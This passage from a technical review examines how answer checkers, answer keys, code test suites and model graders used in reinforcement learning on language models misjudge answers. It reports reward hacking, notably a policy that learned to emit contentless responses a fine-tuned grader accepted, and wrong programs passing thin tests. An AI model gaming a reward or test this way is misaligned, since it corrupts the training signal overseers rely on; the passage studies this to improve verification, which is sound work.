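| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 74.1% |

Both settings of Math-Verify rejected a correct fraction when a full stop followed it. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites that Xin gave to both, so a paper that says it used Math-Verify without naming the setting leaves out an important detail. The three-stage checker never rejected a right answer. It failed only when it crashed or could not read the answer, and in those cases it gave no verdict. This difference helps a programmer repair the checker, but if the training program counts a missing verdict as zero, the policy gets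 the same reward as it would for a rejection.

The simplest checker came first partly because of the scoring method. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the numbers in the second column differ. The exact-match checker rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction (such as 2/4 for 1/2), but these rejections didn't count against it. If they had, its acceptance rate would have been about 87%, no better than the three-stage checker's.

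Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings rather than difficult mathematics. The 93% figure is weaker support for this than it seems, because half of the rewrites that Math-Verify was tested on in its default setting involved spaces and punctuation. It rejected 37.2% of those and a similar share, 37.5%, of rewritten sets, which were much rarer in the audit. The reference answers included 2,000 artificial ones. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. Xin did not train a model, and a model in training would not write all these variants equally often. For instance, a full stop after a boxed answer would normally fall outside the part that the checker extracts.

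Xu and colleagues had a small model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and checked the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training software. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. The researchers then asked two other language models to compare each of these with the key, and counted an answer as right only if both models accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were right. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found one that the models had wrongly accepted.

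Xu and colleagues' summary wrongly describes the 38% as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote about a million answers, so the checker wrongly rejected fewer than 9% of them. Gupta and Joshi also cite a similar result, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a set of 500 MATH problems and accepted no wrong ones. Such checkers do worse on science. In another evaluation in Gupta and Joshi's survey, rule-based checkers recognised 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

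Added words, as in the "odd" example above, caused most of the wrong rejections that Xu and colleagues found. Differences in formatting and notation were the next most common cause. Xin's audit could not have shown this because its main scores excluded added words, which it treated as a matter of what each checker is meant to handle.

Wrong rejections do the most damage when they leave a whole group of responses rejected. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier accepted none of the eight responses to about 50% of the questions, whereas the language models accepted none for only 35%. On the remaining questions, about 15% of the total, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing, because all eight verdicts were the same. Such failures also tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the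 same question (0 would mean they were independent), although shared difficulty may explain part of this.

Xu and colleagues also report that, by the end of training, the checker had wrongly rejected at least one answer to about half of the questions. They suggest that the policy was trying formats the checker could not read. But the figure of about half is a running total, which can never fall, so it does not show that the problem got worse.

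### Checking the rejected answers again

The two language models that found these errors would be too slow and expensive to use throughout training. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller one, TinyV, with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck the answers that Prime Verifier rejects and accept any that are right. TinyV doesn't recheck accepted answers, so any wrong ones among them stay accepted. It added about 6% overhead to training.

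The researchers trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with and without TinyV. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only → with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only → with TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 → 68.7 | 62.7 → 69.1 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 72.4 → 73.4 | 79.8 → 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 → 43.4 | 48.2 → 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 → 32.4 | 38.0 → 37.0 |
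| Average | 51.8 → 54.5 | 57.2 → 60.0 |

On average, TinyV added 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. Most of this came from HardVerify-Math, Xu and colleagues' own test of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check. Across the other three tests, the average gains were only 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training questions also favoured TinyV, because the researchers chose ones on which the rules had wrongly rejected an answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that the researchers do not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. Accepting wrong answers is the main risk of the design, because it is the only kind of mistake that TinyV introduces.

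### Mistakes in the key

Comparing answers more accurately doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that mistakes in large answer keys are a lasting problem, unlike faulty checkers, which engineers can often fix.

Zhu and Kang's evidence from real data concerns Text2SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. The key is a reference query, and the checker runs it and the model's query and compares the results. Zhu and Kang took a random sample of 600 questions from BIRD, a widely used collection. One member of the team proposed corrections and another checked them independently. They corrected 372 of the 600, or 62%. They then trained five models on the original sample and, separately, on the corrected one. On a test with corrected keys, accuracy was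 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original sample. Researchers already knew that BIRD contained many errors, so the 62% is not typical of answer keys. The loss of accuracy is the more useful result, because only the corrections differed between the two samples.

Zhu and Kang also re-examined an earlier report that a model learned mathematics almost as well from answer keys that were all wrong as from correct ones. The earlier researchers had made the wrong keys by collecting a model's answers that didn't match the original key. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these and found that eight were right. Some problems had several right answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had rejected a right answer because it was written in a different form. After a fuller check using language models and manual samples, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys.

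With the remaining keys, the model scored 9 points lower on the 500 MATH problems than a model trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model that was rewarded just for putting something in a box. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

These wrong keys were unusually easy for the policy to match because they came from the model's own typical mistakes. The policy's average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, so anyone who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well. Keys that were random whole numbers did even more harm, leaving the policy worse than before training. Zhu and Kang do not explain why, but matches may have been so rare that a single lucky one had a very large effect on the policy. In their groups of sixteen, one accepted answer gets an advantage of +3.87.

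They also tried five alternatives to GRPO on a training set in which half the keys were wrong. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys. One of them corrects the update for known error rates, but it failed even when given the true rates. It assumes that errors are random, whereas a wrong key produces the same wrong verdict every time its question comes up. For the same reason, experiments with randomly flipped rewards, which some policies tolerate well, are weak evidence about the effect of wrong keys. Of the remedies that Gupta and Joshi survey, only rechecking the keys dealt with this problem.

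For factual questions, the best-documented case is SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short questions, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). To make the key, one person wrote a question and an answer and linked to a source. A second person answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two websites. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. The researchers found that the grader had made 15 mistakes and the third person 13. The other 28 came from faults in the questions or the key, so the researchers put the test's error rate at around 3%. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval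 Reserve.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) audited the same questions for *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's smaller version of the test. They first cut the set to 1,218 questions, mainly to remove near-duplicates and balance the topics, and then compared the keys with other sources. They dropped 101 questions because they were ambiguous or had more than one supported answer, and 44 because the sources disagreed about a number. These 145 questions are 12% of the 1,218, four times OpenAI's estimate.

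The two figures are hard to compare. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong. This would have kept a disproportionate number of bad keys, because a wrong key makes every right answer look wrong. OpenAI's estimate may instead be too low, because the third person could have found the same mistaken website as the first two.

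Haas and colleagues also replaced single numbers with ranges where an exact match made no sense. The key for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, changed from 33.7738 to any value between 33.7586 and 33.8022. With the ranges in place, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, up from 56.5.

### Questions with short, settled answers

An answer key suits the kind of question that OpenAI told SimpleQA's writers to produce, one with a "single, indisputable answer" that would not change over time. The writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. They had to ask which city or which company. About a third of the answers in the set are dates, and another quarter are people's names. The requirement also seems to have led writers to choose facts that were easy to look up. Haas and colleagues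 counted 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and suspect that the way OpenAI rewarded the writers caused this.

SimpleQA is a test, but developers who want answer keys for training face the same pressure, so they collect questions with short, settled answers and train the model on those. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions because its training concentrated on reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

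The effect may occur within mathematics too. Xu and colleagues trained the same two Qwen models on 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR, a collection with easily checked answers, and compared them with models trained on 5,000 harder-to-check questions. Prime Verifier checked the answers in both cases. On HardVerify-Math, the models trained on easily checked questions scored 53.0% and 55.8%, compared with 58.6% and 62.7% for the others. On the remaining tests, neither kind of training was consistently better. These results are only suggestive, because the two collections differ in other ways and half of the HardVerify-Math questions came from the same source as the harder-to-check training questions.

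Developers can make open questions checkable against an answer key by narrowing them, as SimpleQA's writers did. For example, a developer could replace Lambert's request to explain opportunity cost with a question about how much a free concert costs someone who gives up $40 in wages to attend. A program can compare the answer with 40. This tests whether the model can apply the idea in a simple case, but the quality of its explanation no longer affects the reward.

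Multiple choice adds a list of possible answers to the original question. The checker only has to compare a letter, so most of the trouble with formats disappears. But the policy no longer has to produce the answer. It can rule out implausible options, test each one against the question, or guess. With four options, a policy that guesses at random eight times will be right at least once in 90% of groups (1 − 0.75⁸), and whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess receives a positive advantage. Over many questions these accidental rewards should largely cancel out, since useless reasoning does no better than chance, but they make learning noisier. More options would make lucky guesses rarer, but the checker still wouldn't check the reasoning. Wen and colleagues rewarded their reading model only for its choice of option, and its arguments remained unconvincing.

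## Tests that run the answer: program code from HumanEval to SWE-bench

Since most programming problems have many correct solutions, developers check code by running it instead of comparing it with a stored solution. A test runs the program on an input and compares its output with the correct output. Once people have written the tests for a problem, checking any program the policy writes for it takes only computing time.

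The reward is usually 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The test suite (all the tests for one problem) can show that a program is wrong, but it covers only some inputs. Only a formal proof could show that the program is right for every input.

### How a wrong program passes

HumanEval is a widely used set of 164 short Python problems. In one, the program must return the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) show a program by ChatGPT that sorts the items correctly but then converts them to a set, a type of data that does not keep its items in order. The numbers in HumanEval's own tests happen to come out in the right order anyway, so the program passes. A new test in the paper exposes the mistake.

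| First list | Second list | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

HumanEval has an average of 9.6 tests per problem, more than the two that Wen and colleagues' simulated rater ran but still few. Liu and colleagues' system, EvalPlus, raised the average to 764.1. ChatGPT read each problem's reference solution and wrote about 30 demanding inputs. A program then produced hundreds more by making small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. Running the reference solution on the inputs supplied the correct outputs, so nobody had to work them out.

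The researchers retested 26 models from that period. With one attempt per problem, success rates fell by up to 19.3% of their original value. With 100 attempts, where one correct program was enough, they fell by up to 28.9%. GPT-4's score dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%. A small number of tests caused most of the decline. When the researchers cut the suites to about 16 tests per problem, chosen largely because they caught faulty programs, GPT-4 scored 78.0%.

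Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions (11%). One was meant to check whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject 31 December 1999. None of the original tests included such a date, so the fault had gone unnoticed. If EvalPlus had used that solution to produce the expected outputs, its new tests would have failed every correct program, just as a wrong answer key marks correct answers wrong. They therefore rewrote all the reference solutions first.

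### Training on thin tests

Thin tests inflate a model's score, but whether training on them makes a model worse at programming is a separate question. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this directly using MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and the EvalPlus project has generated about 105 more for each. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the problems. The reward depended on the original tests in five runs and on the extra tests in another five. The two sets of runs were otherwise the same, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, publicly fixing the method and the criterion for success before collecting the data.

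The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other group. On 292 problems that neither group had trained on, scored with extra tests, they finished 0.20 points behind. Given the statistical uncertainty, the gap could be as large as 0.75 points, which is within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a negligible effect. The additional reward came from lenient marking and had almost no effect on ability. However, both groups improved by only about two points on these problems, so a gap of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain.

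Zhang also examined all 2,821 recorded answers that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% contained a real bug, so treating every failure as a bug would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs. Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the program, such as a mistake in an extra test or an input that the problem did not allow.

These false positives are systematic, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, but the policy did not learn to produce more of them. They made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. Untrained models already produced the same typical wrong outputs, so Zhang concludes that the weak tests led to rewards for mistakes the model already made, but did not cause it to learn new ones.

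GRPO did little to make the policy favour those mistakes. If a group contains a right program and a wrong one that both pass, both receive the same advantage. Training reinforces only wrong programs when every passing program is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups where anything passed. The wrong programs also varied widely, and all 55 in the largest cluster of such errors were different. Exploiting a gap in the tests for one MBPP problem is unlikely to help with the next, whereas the word "Certainly" in the earlier example would work on every question.

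Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and later trained both for 800 steps. The share of groups in which only wrong programs passed did not grow, although the data for one model were too noisy to rule out a modest rise. The result may not hold for larger models or longer tasks, and in other settings models have sometimes passed tests without solving the task.

### Tests that reject right programs

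HumanEval and MBPP problems need only a few lines of code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problem reports from software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The model receives a report and the project's code, and has to fix the problem. The checker then runs two groups of tests, both hidden from the model: tests that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, and tests that passed both before and after.

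The projects' developers had already written these tests, which saves a lot of work. But they wrote them to check their own fix, and another correct fix may fail because it differs in details that the tests depend on. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove problems with such tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that could unfairly reject valid fixes, but did not look for tests that accept wrong ones.

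Many unfair tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One problem's tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem report never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report did not mention. For example, one report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

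OpenAI audited only the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500. Unfair tests cause failures, so they are bound to be more common in this group. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full set. That is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362. The tests for those problems can't reject every correct fix, because o3 regularly passed them, but they may reject some correct fixes and accept some wrong ones.

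OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that collection too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter screened all 731 public tasks, including models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 for closer review. Agents (language models that can run programs and inspect files) examined these under a researcher's supervision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task.

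| Audit | Tasks in the set | Tasks reviewed closely | Judged faulty | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | 731 | 286 | 200 | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are faulty. Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole set, but it assumes that the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag are all sound. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to name thin tests as a task's main fault (9.4% of all tasks against 4.1%). Thin tests are harder to notice in this kind of audit, because a wrong program that passes looks like a success.

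Developers build training sets in the same way as these test sets. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training collection of about 2,400 such tasks. Two language models looked for requirements in the tests that the problem report did not justify. A suspect requirement counted only if the tests then rejected an actual alternative fix that at least one of the models considered reasonable. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had a test that rejected correct fixes. The figure may be too high, because two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without knowing the outcome and agreed that only 33 were unjustified.

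In a sample of the original tasks, such tests affected 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Model developers often discard the never-solved tasks, assuming they are too hard. This saves computing time but doesn't improve the training signal, since groups of attempts that all fail add nothing to it. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves do more harm, because training on them rewards correct fixes that happen to match the original developers' choices and discourages other correct fixes.

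The researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three runs, the model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on problems from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Discarding the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. About a quarter of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong, but adding tests that caught a quarter of those wrong fixes did not detectably change the scores. This fits with the MBPP result, but it does not show that the wrong fixes were harmless, because most of them still earned rewards.

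### Who writes the tests

Gupta and Joshi conclude that tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs, and that tests written by models err mostly by rejecting correct ones. The SWE-bench audits complicate this conclusion because they found that tests written by people also reject many correct fixes. A test's purpose matters as well as its author. HumanEval's tests check what a problem asks for, whereas a project's tests check a change its developers have already made.

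*ATGen* (2025) calls human-written tests "the gold standard", but writing them takes too much labour to keep up with demand. Models can write far more. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compares the two on real Python bugs. Both kinds of test ran about 85% of the code's lines. The models' tests were about three times as long and tried more unusual inputs (5.0 on average, against 3.0). But when the model had no information about the bug, its tests were unlikely to reach the faulty part of the code, and human-written tests did better. This last comparison is more relevant to training, because nobody knows in advance which bugs a policy will write.

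Models also get the expected result wrong when they write tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to strengthen weak suites were defective, and even the reference fix failed most of them. In one run, a model grader reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. The sample is small. A simple remedy is to run every new test on the reference solution and discard any that it fails. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a method that first removes invalid tests and then keeps a selection that catches different kinds of faulty program. Because some bad tests still get through, the method rewards a program for the share of tests it passes, so that a correct program doesn't lose its whole reward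 over one bad test.

A test that accepts the reference solution can still reject other correct solutions. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the developers of SWE-ABS, which used the reference fixes to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, inspected the tests they had added to all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, they found new tests tied to the way the reference fix behaved, and they revised or removed those tests. Avoiding such tests was easier for EvalPlus, because its problems were short and people had rewritten the solutions that supplied the outputs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that combining programmers' expertise with a model also helped, making the accuracy of the verdicts 10.78% higher than with the tests in LiveCodeBench-v6, an established programming benchmark.

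Repairing existing tasks takes skilled people too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. In the main review, automated audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours, about two per task, deciding which flags were justified. Where the instructions left out something the tests required, an engineer added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a solution from the new instructions, and the team kept the change only if that solution passed.

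Across all rounds of review, the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Together these are a much larger share than OpenAI's 30%, partly because 223 of the repairs changed only the scripts and lists that control the grading. The team discarded 33 of the 89 because their tests were thin. The engineers did not write new tests, so they could do little else with these tasks.

Two hours per task is longer than it takes to write a short answer key, but rating by hand the 64 programs per question in the earlier illustration would take more than ten hours. Developers can also choose which suites to repair first. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each MBPP problem and ran both sets of tests on them. This quick check predicted well where wrong programs would later earn rewards, and 18 of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of the false positives.

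## A language model comparing answers with the key

A checker has to compare the answer to a chemistry question with a key because it can't run the answer. Rules for making this comparison work only for forms that a programmer has foreseen. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected. In the first, the question was how many times the diagonals of a polygon with n sides cross inside it. The key was the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), and the model wrote the same quantity as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. In the second, the key was π/4 and the model gave the angle as 45°. In science, names add to the difficulty. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, told their annotators to treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer, and to accept technical, everyday or Latin terms in biology.

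A programmer can write a rule for each of these cases after seeing it, but new questions will bring new cases. A model grader can handle many of them without a special rule, because it has learned from large amounts of text how people write the same thing in different ways.

### What the grader reads and returns

A grader usually receives the question, the key, the policy's response and instructions for comparing the response with the key. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench* (a separate project from Li and colleagues', despite the name), told their graders to judge only the final result, to rely on the key instead of solving the problem, and to ignore details such as units and rounding. The grader ends with a yes or a no, which a program turns into a reward of 1 or 0. The instructions affect which answers count as right, since a grader that took the instruction about units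 literally would accept "3 minutes" when the key is "3 hours".

The developer also chooses how much of the response to send to the grader. Grading the boxed answer alone takes little compute, but the grader then can't use the rest of the response to interpret it. Li and colleagues collected responses that averaged 4,553 tokens, so sending them whole makes each verdict take much more compute. They found that graders were very sensitive to how much of the response they received.

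The simplest grader is a general-purpose model with a prompt. Developers can also fine-tune a small model on example verdicts, either to write out its reasoning before the verdict or to return the verdict alone. Yan and colleagues note that grading with written reasoning can take about as much computing as producing the responses. The reasoning may not improve accuracy much. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a grader with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on one test set and lowered it from 96.2% to 95.9% on another.

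Grading the 6,122 responses in the first of these sets cost $13.09 without reasoning and $20.15 with it. At those rates, the 1,024,000 verdicts in the earlier illustration would cost about $2,200 or $3,400, while human raters would need 51,200 hours.

DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for R1's reasoning tasks, but according to Yan and colleagues, ByteDance used a model-based reward for Seed1.5-Thinking to get more precise and robust verdicts.

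### Adding a grader to the rules

Huang and colleagues first measured how accurate rule-based checkers are. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics collections, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to decide which answers matched the key. They then ran three common rule-based checkers on the strongest model's answers. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was at least 0.99 on every collection. Recall, the share of right answers that the checkers accepted, was 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 in general science. These are the figures quoted earlier from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

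Recall was also lower for stronger models. They solve more of the difficult questions, whose answers tend to be complicated expressions that the rules can't match.

Since the rules almost never accept a wrong answer, Huang and colleagues kept them and sent only the rejected answers to a model grader, as TinyV does. The grader was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, used with a prompt and no special training. On DeepScaleR, one of the collections, the rules alone accepted about 935 of every 1,000 right answers, and the rules and grader together accepted 968. Based on the reported precision, the number of wrong answers accepted alongside them rose from about 5 to about 14.

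They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DeepScaleR with each checker. Its average score on six mathematics tests reached 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the combination, which added 25.7% to the training time. Most of the 2.3-point gain came from three of the tests. On AIME, for example, the score rose from 15.3% to 20.4%. On GSM8K, where the model was already above 90%, it rose by half a point.

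### More accurate verdicts and worse training

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the grader. They had the same small model judge answers to 1,000 DeepScaleR questions, kept the judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's, and trained the model on about 20,000 of them. On answers that the rules had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the grader's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. Both improvements should have made it a better source of reward.

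The reward from this grader rose sharply after about 450 steps of training on DeepScaleR. At 8,192 responses per step, that is nearly 3.7 million responses, so a short trial would have missed the rise. At each checkpoint (a saved version of the policy), the researchers also used GPT-4o to score the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions, and this reference reward fell steeply towards the end. The policy had learned to produce responses with no real content, which the grader accepted.

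The same thing happened after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1, a mathematics collection, and after about 200 on WebInstruct-Verified, a general science collection. The table compares this grader with general-verifier, a published grader of the same size. Both write out their reasoning, and both judged only answers that the rules had rejected. Scores are percentages.

| Training questions | Test | Before training | Rules only | Rules and general-verifier | Rules and Huang and colleagues' grader |
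|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Six mathematics tests | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six mathematics tests | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they understate the damage to the final policy. On the science questions, the policy trained with the compromised grader did no better than it had before training.

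The table also shows that fine-tuning does not always make a grader exploitable, since the researchers saw no sign of reward hacking with general-verifier. They saw none with the untrained grader either, but they suspect their policy was too weak to find that grader's flaws.

They had more confidence in graders that return a verdict without reasoning. A grader's written reasoning depends on the response, so a policy may learn to steer it towards acceptance. The policy has less to exploit when the grader writes none. They tested this by training with a 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, the grader that Chen and colleagues developed, again behind the rules. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference reward throughout. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME, a test of 30 problems, which is only slightly above the 20.4% with the untrained grader. One stable run is encouraging, but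 general-verifier also stayed stable while writing out its reasoning, so the absence of reasoning can't fully explain the stability.

### How far to trust the reference

All these comparisons depend on GPT-4o's judgments. Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against two people on 1,000 examples and found an agreement of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two people were volunteer classmates who followed the same written instructions as GPT-4o. The check covered only ordinary answers, but GPT-4o's judgments matter most for responses from a policy that has adapted to a grader over hundreds of training steps.

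GPT-4o also supplied the verdicts used to train the fine-tuned grader. If GPT-4o accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the grader may accept it too, and the training reward and reference reward would then rise together without a gap. A gap is therefore good evidence of reward hacking, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against it. The same problem affects the stable run with xVerify, because Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to label much of xVerify's training data. The test scores are a useful second check because they depend on different questions with their own answer keys.

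### Ordinary and disputed answers

Yan and colleagues used human verdicts as their standard. They gathered questions with keys from 41 sources and had 22 models answer 8,000 of them. For each question, at least two annotators judged four responses, two that a language model had marked right and two it had marked wrong, and a more senior annotator settled disagreements. All six annotators were students or graduates with some months' experience researching reasoning in language models. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response, so guessing would score 50%.

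The annotators could see the model's verdicts as they worked, which may have influenced them. They don't seem to have simply copied the verdicts, because the same model later agreed with only 83% of the final labels.

To build a harder set, the researchers collected about 1.45 million responses and had five strong models grade them. They kept the responses on which the models split three to two, and people labelled a sample of these without seeing the models' verdicts. Of the final 1,000 responses, 709 were wrong. The researchers attribute this to larger models tending to accept wrong answers, which is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones when the verdict is used as a reward.

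| Checker | Ordinary responses | Disputed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-0.5B, fine-tuned | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| xVerify-8B, fine-tuned | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 87.9% |

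The first row isn't in the paper but follows from the number of wrong responses in each set. It shows how little some graders add on disputed responses. GPT-4o, the reference in Huang and colleagues' experiments, beats a program that rejects everything by less than two points. The rules do better than GPT-4o here partly because they reject so much. Fine-tuning helps most on this set, where CompassVerifier-32B, from another family of models trained for the task, equals a general-purpose model nearly four times its size. (The paper's text gives 72.4% as the highest score on the disputed set, but its own table contains the higher figures.)

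Even good graders made some predictable mistakes on the ordinary set. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 87% on answers with several values whose order didn't matter, because graders often reject the right values when they are in a different order from the key. Its accuracy on equations was 78%. Graders tended to reject an unsimplified expression because it looked different from the key, without checking whether the two were equal.

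### How well accuracy carries over

The smallest xVerify model scores surprisingly low. Chen and colleagues trained it on responses from 15 models to questions from 17 collections. GPT-4o labelled every response twice, with different prompts, and people then checked the harder mathematics problems and any response whose two labels differed. People checked every label in the test sets. Chen and colleagues also rewrote some answers in equivalent forms to teach the model that a change of notation doesn't matter.

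On the main test set, this 0.5-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict 96.9% of the time, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. Much of that difference comes from multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify isn't designed to handle. On mathematics alone, the model was right 94.6% of the time and Math-Verify 86.7%.

The order was reversed on Yan and colleagues' questions with numerical answers, where Math-Verify scored 85.6% and the small xVerify model 79.6%. Larger versions of xVerify did better, but they also lost accuracy on unfamiliar questions. A 9-billion-parameter version scored 89.1% on the university and competition questions that Li and colleagues collected in four sciences. It scored 96.5% in chemistry, 91.8% in physics and 89.2% in biology, which implies only about 79% in mathematics. A model of that size had scored 96% in mathematics on Chen and colleagues'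 own test. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned graders tended to miss right answers written in unusual ways, while general-purpose graders were more likely to accept wrong answers. A developer therefore needs to test a grader on responses like those it will judge in training.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the scores they gave checkers predict success in training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with five different checkers. Training with two prompted graders that had scored 94.8% and 92.0% on the ordinary set clearly improved the model's results on other mathematics tests. Two others had scored 81.1% and 61.0%, and the researchers report that weak graders like these may even make the model worse. The fifth checker was Math-Verify. Its overall score of 67% is a poor guide to its usefulness for training on mathematics, because that score includes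 the multiple-choice and text questions that its rules handle badly.

Five checkers are too few to establish a minimum accuracy. The experiment suggests that a poor grader makes a bad reward, and Huang and colleagues' results show that a fairly accurate one can too if the policy learns to exploit its weaknesses. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect reward hacking. It uses a fixed set of responses, none of which came from a policy being trained against the grader under test.

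### Grading without a key

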